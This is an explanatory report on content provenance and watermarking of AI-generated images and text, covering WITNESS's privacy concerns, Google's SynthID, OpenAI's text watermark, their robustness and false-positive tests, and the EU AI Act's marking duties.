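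In 2013 WITNESS helped release InformaCam, now called ProofMode, an app that gathered metadata and signed photographs and videos so that others could verify them. It was an early example of the tools that human rights defenders and citizen journalists use to make their footage more believable. WITNESS therefore doesn't want to abolish provenance records, and its proposals are mostly about what they should leave out.

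In its comments on a draft of the EU's Code, WITNESS distinguished system provenance from personal provenance. System provenance covers which tools and models were involved, what they did and in what order, and WITNESS wanted companies to be required to keep it. Personal provenance covers anything that leads back to individuals, original source files or identifying circumstances, and WITNESS wanted it protected by default. It said metadata should leave out personal information unless it is strictly necessary or the user chooses to include it, and that people should be able to have it removed. WITNESS objected that the draft made the whole chain of records optional to protect privacy, when only the personal part needed that protection. It also warned that countries without Europe's data protection law would probably copy the Code, including its gaps.

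Defenders of the standard reply that it already allows for most of this. Using it is voluntary, its core leaves out personal identity, and an editor can redact one assertion while the rest of the record remains verifiable. In C2PA's example, a human rights organisation uses redaction to protect the person who filmed the police. The record must disclose the redaction, which is fair to the viewer but may also alert an investigator.

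These protections depend on people knowing about them in time. Redaction helps only if it happens before the file reaches someone who could misuse it, and a witness filming on a phone may never have heard of a manifest. The specification strongly encourages software makers to let users control what the record includes, but does not require it. Durable credentials use a watermark to recover the record after a platform strips the metadata. A source who takes a screenshot to remove the metadata may therefore believe the record is gone when the watermark in the picture still leads to a copy in a database.

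The conflict is milder for AI-generated pictures, because viewers mainly need to know that a machine made the picture, and system provenance covers that. Some risk remains for people such as a satirist who generates a caricature of a president. OpenAI's metadata omits the user but includes the time of generation to the second, and a government that could force the company to open its logs might need little else to identify the satirist. Rounding the time to the day would make such a search much harder, and viewers would lose almost no useful information.

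WITNESS warned that patchy labelling creates a "systematic bias" in favour of labelled content. This may hurt people who remove their records to stay safe. If an activist strips the time and place from a genuine video of a beating, viewers may trust it less than a signed video from the police.

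## Invisible watermarks in images: Google's SynthID

A screenshot strips a picture's metadata but copies its pixels, so a watermark in the pixels can survive. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, developed SynthID, the best-known image watermark and the one in the Maduro picture. Google applies it to all the images its AI generates, and several other companies, including OpenAI, have adopted it. Google also uses the name for its audio, video and text watermarks, though the text version works quite differently.

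### How software finds a signal nobody can see

A watermark can be too faint to see and still be easy to detect, because it extends over the whole picture. An older and simpler method than Google's shows why. Suppose a picture is 512 by 512 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. A program uses a secret random pattern to raise the brightness of half the pixels by one and lower the other half by one. Nobody would notice the change. To check a picture, the detector adds up the brightness of the pixels that the pattern raises and subtracts the brightness of the rest.

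In an unmarked picture, the two totals almost cancel. If pixels typically differ from the picture's average brightness by 50, the totals typically differ by about 25,600 by chance. In a marked picture, each of the 262,144 pixels also adds one to the difference, which raises it by about ten times the typical chance difference. If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its area, the added amount is still about five times the typical chance difference for a picture of that size. The detector reports a watermark when the difference exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 3.1 times the typical chance difference gives a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and a higher one would produce fewer false alarms but miss more marked pictures.

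This simple method fails when the pattern no longer lines up with the pixels, which can happen if someone enlarges the picture by 3% or rotates it slightly. Newer systems use neural networks that learn a signal that can withstand such changes.

### Training the two networks

In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe how Google built its system. An encoder network takes a finished picture and returns a copy with slightly different pixel values. A decoder network scores how likely any picture is to contain the watermark. During training, software alters marked and unmarked pictures, for example by compressing or rotating them, and the decoder tries to tell which ones are marked. The training process then adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the decoder's errors. The encoder gradually learns to make a signal that survives the alterations, and the decoder learns to recover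 it.

With no other constraint, the encoder would learn to make the mark so strong that people could see it. The training therefore limits how much the picture may change:

minimise E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ] subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ a random alteration. The penalty ℓ is large when the decoder is wrong, where +1 means marked and −1 means unmarked, and E is the average over many pictures and alterations. The distance d measures how different the marked copy looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε makes the watermark easier to recover but easier to see.

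The watermark can also contain a short message, called a payload, which might identify the company whose generator made the image. A longer payload is harder to hide and recover. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, has a 136-bit payload.

Google's researchers found that no automatic measure of the visible difference between an original image and its marked copy could replace human judgement. Members of the team compared originals and marked copies side by side and tried to pick out the marked ones. The goal was a success rate close to 50%, which is what guessing would produce. Outside raters saw one picture at a time and looked for flaws. Logos, pixel art and other pictures with large plain areas were among the difficult cases, because they have little texture to hide a signal. The researchers say a system can leave nearly uniform images unmarked, so a checker might find no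 watermark in a very plain AI-made logo even if nobody has altered it.

### Marking after generation or inside the generator

SynthID marks a picture after the generator has finished it. In 2023, two research teams published alternatives that add the mark during generation. Stable Signature, developed by Pierre Fernandez and colleagues at Meta, retrains the last part of the generator, which produces the pixels, so that every picture contains the same hidden message. Many image generators begin with random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. Tree-Ring, developed by Yuxin Wen and colleagues, hides a pattern of rings in the frequencies of that noise. Its detector runs the process backwards to estimate the original noise, then checks it for the rings.

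Adding the watermark inside the generator needs no extra step at the end, and some methods of this kind cause no loss of quality. But they may reduce the variety of pictures a model makes, which is very hard to test for. Adding the watermark afterwards always changes the picture slightly and causes a delay, which Google tries to keep below 10% of the generation time.

Gowal and colleagues chose to add the watermark after an image is generated, mainly because Google has many models and keeps replacing them. A separate encoder can put the same watermark on every model's output. If each model had its own watermark, a checker would have to run many detectors on every image, and even one detector takes a lot of computation if it relies on a backward calculation, as Tree-Ring's does.

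### What survives ordinary handling

Google's researchers tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They resized the pictures to 512 by 512 pixels, watermarked them and applied 30 kinds of everyday changes, first at random strengths and then at the most severe setting for each. They set the detection threshold to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows the share of watermarked pictures detected for SynthID-O and for Watermark Anything, a Meta system that came second overall.

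| Kind of change | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, most severe | Watermark Anything, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.38% |
| Changes of shape or position, such as cropping and rotation | 99.98% | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several changes combined | 99.96% | 98.06% | 55.96% |
| All 30 changes | 99.98% | 99.72% | 83.37% |

These rates are much better than those for the text watermark in the newspaper example. A positive result multiplies the odds that a picture carries the watermark by about 1,000, compared with 69 for the Spanish letters. A negative result divides the odds by about 5,000 when the picture has been through changes of random strength, so it is strong evidence that the picture never had this watermark. The picture may still have come from a generator that doesn't use it.

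The test probably overstates somewhat how well the system works. Google's researchers chose the changes and had trained the networks to withstand a wide range of them. They also marked ordinary photographs, which are easier than logos or pixel art. The results are also for the partner version, not the one in Google's own products. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, found no accuracy rates in the documents for Google's public checker.

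The paper has no separate figure for screenshots. A screenshot can resize, crop and recompress a picture, so the results for combined changes are probably the closest guide. In summer 2026 people circulated a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in hospital. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark survived screenshots and sharing on several platforms. In the Maduro case, by contrast, the checker found SynthID only in small areas of the clearer copy. Neither case shows how often the watermark survives, because news reports cover the pictures in which someone found it.

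### How SynthID spread

Google announced SynthID in August 2023 for pictures from Imagen, its image generator at the time. The early detection tool reported one of three confidence levels, according to Google DeepMind. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. The total passed 100 billion images and videos in May 2026 and was over 180 billion by October, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

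OpenAI adopted SynthID on 19 May 2026 for images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface. In these images, the watermark is a backup for Content Credentials. OpenAI extended it to audio on 31 July, according to the company's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The technology news site daily.dev also lists the chipmaker Nvidia, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as adopters. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, according to the European Broadcasting Union.

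As more companies joined, checking became awkward because each company's tool read only its own marks. Gemini could recognise only content from Google's AI, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, and OpenAI's checker was limited to OpenAI's output, so someone with a suspicious picture might have to try both. Google had opened a separate checking website, the SynthID Detector, in May 2025, but only to selected testers (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*).

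Google opened that website to everyone on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account can now upload an image, video or audio file. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the website detects SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple due to follow. Users face daily limits and may not use software to check files in bulk. Rijo reports that Google deletes each upload after giving the result but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours. People can still check for Google's own marks in Gemini, Search and Chrome.

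SynthID watermarks are added far more often than people check for them. Between May and October 2026, the number of watermarked items grew by about 80 billion, or roughly 570 million a day, while people made about one million checks a day. Gowal and colleagues had expected detectors to run far more often than encoders, because they assumed social media, search engines and AI developers would scan most of what appears on the web. Most viewers will learn that an item is watermarked only if platforms check automatically and show the result.

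### False marks on real photographs

In tests, researchers have removed invisible watermarks from AI-generated pictures and forged them onto real ones. Forgery can do as much damage as removal, though it gets less attention.

A picture whose watermark has been removed looks like any other unmarked picture, which a careful viewer already knows may be AI-made. A forged watermark is harder to guard against, because people rightly treat a positive result as strong evidence. Suppose a witness photographs soldiers firing into a crowd, and the army claims that AI made the picture and circulates a copy with a forged watermark. Anyone who checks that copy will get a result that supports the army's claim. A press photographer could respond with the original file and the camera's signature, but an anonymous witness who had removed that signature for safety could not. Once people know that watermarks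 can be forged, someone who posts an AI-made picture can also claim that its watermark is forged.

A false positive can harm an honest person even if nobody forged anything. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's checker labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation. It says on its website that the system can, in very rare cases, find a watermark that isn't there. Even a 0.1% false-positive rate would produce 500 false alarms a day if half of the million daily checks involved unmarked files. A public checker therefore needs a much lower rate than the one in the ImageNet test.

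Gowal and colleagues describe two defences against forgery. The encoder can make the watermark depend on the picture, so that a watermark copied from one picture is unlikely to work on another. The company can also store a fingerprint of every picture it generates and accept a watermark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. A real photograph with a forged watermark should then fail, because the company never generated it. But storing billions of fingerprints is expensive, and accidental matches become more common as the database grows. They suggest keeping fingerprints only for a limited time, but the company could then not check older pictures this way.

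A flaw in the encoder is also difficult to repair. Google can update its detector at any time, but it can't change the watermarks in pictures that people have already downloaded, so the detector has to keep recognising the old watermark, and a forger could keep imitating it.

### Secret detectors and dependence on the company

Google lets anyone use its detector but doesn't release copies of it. An attacker with a copy could study how the network reaches its answers and test altered images in private, without limit. When the detector runs on Google's servers, the attacker sees only the result, and Google can limit the number of attempts. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks from outside too expensive on a large scale.

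Outsiders have to trust Google's results. They can't see where it has set the threshold, and an update may change the answer for a picture someone has already checked. The ban on bulk checks makes it harder to defeat the system through repeated attempts, but it also stops an independent researcher from running 10,000 unmarked photographs through the website to measure the false-positive rate.

When Gemini gives a wrong answer about a watermark, it can be hard for outsiders to find the cause. In January 2026 the White House posted an altered picture that showed the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) reports that Gemini gave contradictory answers about whether Google's AI had altered the picture. Later that year the fact-checking organisation Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini mixed up results for different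 pictures within one chat, a problem Google said in July it had fixed. In such cases the watermark detector may have worked correctly while the chatbot misreported its result, but only Google could check. Google's checking website avoids the risk of misreporting by answering only "detected" or "not detected".

Content Credentials don't have this problem, because anyone can check their signatures independently. Researchers would like to put a digital signature inside a watermark, but common signatures are 512 bits long and SynthID-O holds only 136. A single wrong bit also makes a signature invalid, and after the most severe combined changes in Google's test, the decoder read only about 89% of the bits correctly, leaving around 14 of the 136 wrong. Correcting those errors would take even more space.

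### Models that people run themselves

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the network learned in training, so that people can run it on their own computers. SynthID works well in Gemini because Google controls everything between the prompt and the download. With an open-weight model, the user has that control and can leave out a separate watermarking step. Stability AI, which publishes the Stable Diffusion models, uses an older type of invisible watermark. Gowal and colleagues write that it has flaws compared with newer neural methods and that its use is difficult to track.

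Stable Signature builds the watermark into the model's weights, so there is no separate watermarking step to skip. It should mark images made with the model as published. But anyone who has the weights can change them, so it can't stop someone determined to produce unmarked images.

Detection is also harder to arrange. Publishing the detector lets everyone check pictures, but it makes the mark particularly easy to remove. If the developer keeps it secret, somebody has to run a checking service for a model that earns them little or nothing from each user. The paper argues that in an open system, preventing forged marks matters more than preventing removal.

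*Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) points out that Google's public checker misses most output from open-source models. If the man in Spain had made his Maduro picture with one of these models, fact-checkers would probably have found no watermark and would have had to rely on classifiers like Detesia's and on ordinary reporting.

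## Text watermarks: why OpenAI held one back and Google released one

An image can hold a hidden watermark in slight changes to hundreds of thousands of pixels. Text has much less room for one, because readers notice a single wrong letter and a simple program can delete invisible characters. The main text watermarks therefore influence which of several suitable words the model picks as it writes. Google has marked Gemini's text this way since 2024 and has published the method. OpenAI built a similar watermark earlier but chose not to release it, and did not announce one for ChatGPT until October 2026.

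### How a language model chooses words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. After "The sky this morning is", the model might give "overcast" a probability of 55% and "grey" 45%. Because the draw is random, two people who ask the same question may get different words.

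Entropy measures how much choice the model has in picking the next word. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the choice between "overcast" and "grey" comes close, at 0.99 bits. After "The capital of France is", the model might give "Paris" a 99% probability and one other word the remaining 1%, for an entropy of only 0.08 bits. A watermark needs entropy because it can steer the model only where more than one word will do.

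*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's method and notes that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next tokens. Training on human feedback can have the same effect. Text watermarks may therefore become harder to detect as models improve.

### Counting words from a secret list

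One family of watermarks changes the model's probabilities. The best-known example is the green-list method, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before each token, software uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. It then makes every green token somewhat more likely. If "overcast" is green and "grey" is red, the chance of "overcast" might rise from 55% to 70%. The same boost would raise the chance of an alternative to "Paris" from 1% to only about 2%, so the model would still nearly always name the right city.

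A detector with the key can recreate each split and count the green tokens, or hits. In unmarked text, about half the tokens will be green by chance. For a text of T tokens, the detector calculates:

z = (hits − T/2) / √(T/4)

The numerator is the number of hits above what chance would give, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. A text of 200 tokens with 120 hits has 20 more than expected. The typical variation is about 7.1, so z is 2.8, a score that only two or three in 1,000 unmarked texts would reach. If a text of 400 tokens has 240 hits, the share of hits is still 60%, but z is 4.0, which only three or four in 100,000 unmarked texts would reach. Doubling the length doubles the excess from 20 hits to 40, while the chance variation grows only from 7.1 to 10. This is why a detector can give strong evidence of a watermark in an essay but only weak evidence in a short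 email, even if the same model wrote both with the same watermark.

The green-list method lowers output quality because the model no longer follows its own probabilities exactly. The loss is small in prose, but code is more sensitive because one badly chosen token can break a program. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) cites a study in which applying a watermark of this kind at every token made generated programs less likely to pass their tests. Applying it only at high-entropy tokens avoided most of this harm.

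### Changing only the source of randomness

The second family leaves the probabilities unchanged and uses the key to make the random draw. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed the idea in 2022 while working at OpenAI. In his scheme, the software uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The software then picks the word with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. If r is 0.6 for "overcast" and 0.5 for "grey", the results are 0.40 and 0.21, so the software picks "overcast". The formula ensures that a word with a probability of 55% is picked under 55% of keys.

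Winning words tend to have high values of r. A detector with the key can recalculate r for every word in a text and check whether the values are unusually high, without the prompt or the model's probabilities. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson told a reader that detecting the watermark without them was the main technical problem his scheme solved.

In its basic form, the scheme has no other source of randomness, so someone who asks for a poem twice with the same prompt would get the same poem both times. Google's SynthID-Text avoids this by keeping some of the draw random.

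SynthID-Text chooses each token through a small tournament. In a one-round version, the software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities, and it may draw the same word twice. The key and the four preceding tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every word in the vocabulary. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The table shows the results when "overcast" has a probability of 55% and "grey" 45%, averaged over all possible keys.

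| The two draws | How often | Chance that "overcast" wins | Winner's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "overcast" | 30.25% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Both "grey" | 20.25% | 0% | 0.50 |
| One of each | 49.5% | 50% | 0.75 |
| All cases | 100% | 55% | 0.62 |

"Overcast" still appears 55% of the time, the same as without a watermark. But the winner's mean score rises from 0.50 to about 0.62, and the detector looks for that increase. The increase comes entirely from cases where the two draws differ. In those cases, a word with a score of 1 wins for three quarters of keys.

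Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the general formula for one round:

mean score = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

Here C is the chance that two draws produce the same word, found by adding up the squared probabilities. For "overcast" and "grey", C is 0.505. For "Paris" at 99% and one alternative at 1%, C is about 0.98, and the mean score is only 0.505, because the software nearly always draws "Paris" twice and the key rarely affects which word is chosen.

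That small difference in scores has a large effect on detection. If every choice in a text were like the one between "overcast" and "grey", a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have an even chance of finding the watermark after about 90 tokens. If every choice were like "Paris", it would need about 55,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, because predictable text carries almost no watermark.

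With any one key, the probabilities do change. If the key gives "overcast" a score of 1 and "grey" a score of 0, "overcast" loses only when both draws are "grey", so its chance rises to about 80%. If the scores are reversed, its chance falls to about 30%. The two cases are equally common, so they cancel out over many keys. Since the scores also depend on the preceding tokens, the same key may raise the chance of "overcast" in one sentence and of "grey" in the next.

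The exact balance depends on having two candidates in each match. With three candidates, the mean score would rise to 0.69, but "overcast" would win only 54.4% of the time. Dathathri and colleagues call this a distortionary setting, which gives a stronger watermark but somewhat lower quality. Google uses the two-candidate version in Gemini.

Google's experiments mostly used 30 rounds, each with its own set of scores. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion draws for each token, but the software can calculate the result without making them. Each round uses up some of the available entropy, so later rounds add less to the signal. The software leaves a token unmarked if the four tokens before it have already preceded a marked token in the same answer. Otherwise the key would keep favouring the same continuation, and the text might get stuck in a loop.

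### Google's test on 20 million answers

Google published the paper in *Nature* in October 2024 and released the code so that other developers could use it. In Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind said a watermark should leave meaning and quality unchanged, be accurate, and work at a large scale without much extra computation.

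To test whether the watermark affected quality, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. It then compared how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark, and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Both differences were small enough to be chance.

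In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. The answers came from Gemma, a Google model that anyone can download. The raters had no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark also added little delay, raising the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds in one test.

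The live test was large and used random assignment, so it is good evidence that ordinary users didn't notice a loss of quality. It is weaker evidence on accuracy, because people can give a thumbs-up to an answer without spotting a mistake in it. Google ran the test itself and reported only totals. But mathematically, the watermark should not change the average quality of a single answer, and Nemecek and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality in prose when they tested Google's public code on two open-weight models.

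Neither of Google's quality tests could show whether answers had become more alike. Suppose 100 students ask for an opening sentence for the same essay. Each sentence may be as good as usual, but more of them will match, because the same key favours the same words each time. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge some loss of variety. On 2 December 2026 the French AI company Mistral published a watermark that uses several secret keys to reduce the problem. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports that 91–95% of marked texts are detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and that they are almost as varied as unmarked texts.

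Google's researchers compared SynthID-Text with Aaronson's type of scheme on texts of equal length. At a false-positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text detected more of the marked texts, and its advantage was greatest where entropy was low. They also tested a detector that can return no verdict when the evidence is unclear, which keeps error rates down but leaves some texts unclassified.

Dathathri and colleagues write that SynthID-Text, like image watermarks, depends on companies choosing to use it, is hard to enforce on open models and can be removed or forged. Editing also weakens the signal, especially when another language model paraphrases the text. They therefore present watermarking as a complement to other detection methods.

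Other developers can use the code Google released to watermark their own models' text, but they can't check text from Gemini without Google's key. According to Aaronson, Google heavily restricted access to its detector, so the watermark was of limited use to his academic colleagues who wanted to know whether students were cheating.

### Why OpenAI kept its watermark back

OpenAI could have released a text watermark before Google did. After Aaronson worked out his scheme in autumn 2022, his colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it. The Wall Street Journal revealed the unreleased tool in August 2024, and OpenAI confirmed that it existed by updating an earlier post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The company said it had put images, video and audio first because people widely consider them riskier. It also raised several objections to marking text.

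OpenAI's main technical objection was that people could evade the watermark. According to The Decoder (2024), the tool worked well after small changes to the text, but less well when someone translated it or had another model rewrite it. A user could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words, then delete the characters. This works because each word's score depends partly on the tokens before it. Deleting the special characters changes those tokens, so the detector calculates scores unrelated to the ones used when ChatGPT picked the words.

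Ordinary editing does similar damage more slowly. If each score depends on a token and the four before it, replacing one token can spoil five scores. Delbianco and colleagues calculate the share of scores that survive as (1 − δ)^5, where δ is the share of tokens replaced at random. Replacing 10% leaves 59% of the scores intact, and replacing 25% leaves 24%. The detector can't separate the spoiled scores from the intact ones, so they dilute the evidence. To get equally strong evidence, it would need nearly three times as much text after 10% replacement and about 18 times as much after 25%.

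A stronger design can't remove the problem entirely. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that no watermark can resist every attempt at removal by an attacker who can keep altering a text and judge whether each version is still as good as the original. Watermarks can still be useful against people who don't try to remove them, such as a student who pastes in an essay and may change only a few words. OpenAI's objection is much stronger for a propaganda operation, which can automatically run every text through a second model.

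OpenAI also worried about false accusations. It considered the false-positive rate low for any single text, but if universities checked a million essays that students had written themselves, even a 1% rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

The company could have reduced these errors by setting a stricter threshold. In the green-list example, a 1% false-positive rate requires a z of about 2.3, and a 0.01% rate requires about 3.7. The 200-token text, with a z of 2.8, would be flagged only at the first threshold, while the 400-token text, with a z of 4.0, would be flagged at both. A strict threshold therefore misses few long, unedited essays but many short texts. It would also still wrongly flag 100 of the million essays, and those students would have to defend themselves against a statistical result they can't check.

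### Watermark detectors and style-based classifiers

Many of the false accusations people have experienced come from post-hoc classifiers, which guess from a text's style whether AI wrote it. These classifiers can check text from any company's model without that company's help, and Aaronson sends colleagues who suspect cheating to one called Pangram. But OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy, and detection may get harder as models learn to write more like people.

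Delbianco and colleagues give a formula for the limit on such tools. Suppose someone shows a classifier one human text and one AI text and asks it to pick out the AI one. If d measures how much the two kinds of writing differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, even the best possible classifier can be right at most this often:

1/2 + d − d²/2

If d is 0.2, the limit is 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. A watermark makes marked text differ from human writing in a way only someone with the key can measure. This can increase d without changing how the text reads.

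Classifiers and watermark detectors also produce false positives for different reasons. Classifiers tend to flag predictable writing as AI-made, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler phrases, so they are more likely to be falsely accused. With a watermark detector, each word's score is effectively random if a person wrote the text, whatever their style. The company can therefore calculate how often chance alone will produce a high total and set the threshold accordingly.

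That calculation assumes the coin tosses are independent. If a contract repeats the same clause 30 times, a detector that ignores repetition will count the same tosses 30 times, and a lucky result could look like strong evidence. Delbianco and colleagues also warn that length, language and topic can affect the scores, so companies need to test their detectors on many kinds of text.

OpenAI's concern about non-native speakers remains even if the detector makes no mistakes. A journal editor might find a genuine watermark in a paper by a researcher in Seoul and think ChatGPT did the research, when it only improved the English. A native speaker may never need that help. This is a good reason to be careful about what people infer from a watermark, but a weaker reason to have none. Without a watermark, the editor may turn to a classifier that is more likely to misjudge the researcher's unaided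 writing.

### The fear of losing customers

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back. When it surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a competitor did not, and 69% expected such technology to lead to false accusations, the Wall Street Journal reported. In a separate survey OpenAI commissioned that month, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to a passage from the newspaper quoted by Willison (2024).

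Aaronson says that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly about this risk. People don't always do what they tell a survey, but the incentive to hold back a watermark is clear enough. A watermark mostly benefits teachers, editors and readers, while the company that adds it may lose the users who least want their use of AI detected. If all the large companies add one, those users have fewer alternatives. Aaronson had hoped that a law would solve this problem, and he thanked the EU when companies began to act.

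### OpenAI's new watermark

OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain on 5 October 2026, as part of its response to the AI Act. ChatGPT and Codex would begin marking eligible text for users in the EU "over the coming weeks" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Developers anywhere could turn it on for some models through OpenAI's API, where it would be off by default. OpenAI said it was not making text watermarks a global default at launch, and it planned to release the technology as open source.

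Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's technical paper, explains the method in an interview with 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In Li's simplified example, a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average across keys is still 50%, but any one key makes the choice less random, reducing its entropy from 1 bit to 0.88 bits. Aaronson's original scheme would reduce it to zero. textGrain sets a budget for this loss, so OpenAI can decide how much variety to give up for a stronger signal. Li warns that settings chosen for English can't simply be reused for Chinese.

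OpenAI reports no meaningful loss in its Astra model's benchmark performance with the watermark on. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector found about 80% of watermarked 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

The tests also support the company's old concern about evasion. In one test on passages of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, the detector found 92% of the unedited passages. It found 66% after software replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and only 17% after software replaced 25%. A longer essay should withstand the same proportion of changes better, but someone who has another model rewrite the whole essay would probably escape detection at any length.

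OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarks as an early technology with "significant limitations". At launch, the company restricted the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. This should prevent many careless accusations, but it keeps the tool from most people who might want it. For example, a teacher in Lyon could receive an essay with a strong ChatGPT watermark and have no way to detect it.

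## The EU AI Act's duty on the companies that build generators

OpenAI announced its text watermark as part of its response to Article 50(2) of the AI Act. The article requires providers to ensure that their generators' outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or ...". Their technical solutions must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

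Article 50(2) doesn't explain these terms, but the European Commission's Guidelines do. The Guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Code, which Bontcheva and colleagues drafted, translates the terms into engineering tasks. A company can decline to sign the Code but must still comply with Article 50(2).

### Marking and detection

The duty applies to providers anywhere in the world if they offer a generator in the EU or people use its output there. A provider that stays out of the EU market is not covered merely because a few pictures reach Europe in ways it could not foresee. A company that retrains another firm's generator and offers it under its own name becomes a provider itself.

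The provider must mark the generator's output no matter who uses it. In one of the Commission's examples, someone makes deepfakes for a personal Christmas card. The sender doesn't have to label them, because the use is purely personal, but the provider must still mark them. If the rules had applied in January 2026, Google would also have had to mark the Maduro picture.

A machine-readable mark is one that software can recognise and extract without a person's help. Providers may also add a visible mark, such as Gemini's sparkle, but that would not be enough by itself. Article 50(2) therefore didn't stop Google from making the sparkle optional 12 days after the rules took effect, because SynthID stayed in the file.

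The provider must also give people who may come across the content a way to check it, with results that humans can read. The Commission states that marking without a means of detection does not comply. The companies for which Indicator and WITNESS found no detector in August 2026 may therefore still have needed to provide one, however good their watermarks were.

Under Article 50(5), people should get the information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". For machine-readable marks, the Commission takes this to mean the moment when someone who wants to verify a picture opens a detector, though a literal reading might require telling everyone who sees an AI picture.

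Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this approach "Machine-Only Transparency", because a friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Article 50(4) leaves visible labels to publishers and requires them only for deepfakes and some text. Platforms could tell many more viewers that content is AI-generated by reading the marks and showing a label, but the Commission only encourages them to help. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge expects that providers will have to work with platforms to make the marks visible, according to a Politico article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Until that happens, Ball's criticism holds for most viewers. The obvious alternative is a compulsory visible stamp on every output, but it would have all the drawbacks of Sora's and Gemini's visible marks.

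### The four quality requirements

The table gives the Commission's meaning of each requirement, with examples from marks already in use.

| Requirement | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The marks and the detector together let people distinguish the system's output from other content | A person who checks a picture gets an answer they can understand |
| Reliable | The detector is accurate on unaltered content of every kind the system makes | OpenAI's detector found 92% of unedited passages of 400 tokens |
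| Robust | The detector stays accurate after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks | The same detector found 17% after software replaced a quarter of the words |
| Interoperable | Detection works across companies, whichever marking technique each one uses | One website can check pictures from both Google and OpenAI |

A mark can meet one requirement and fail another. Content Credentials are interoperable but easily lost. SynthID is robust, but for months Google's and OpenAI's checkers couldn't read each other's marks.

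Providers have to meet the four requirements only as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Commission takes "state of the art" to mean accepted good practice, which excludes laboratory methods that aren't ready for use. Feasibility doesn't depend on an individual company's resources, so a start-up can't call a method infeasible just because it has few engineers. The standard can also rise. If a better text watermark becomes normal practice by 2028, a detection rate that was acceptable in 2026 may no longer be good enough.

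### What providers have to mark

Article 50(2) covers audio, images, video and text, including virtual reality and works that combine human and AI material. In a video, the provider must mark both the pictures and the sound. If an AI agent writes a long report for its user, the provider must mark the report but not the agent's intermediate reasoning or web requests.

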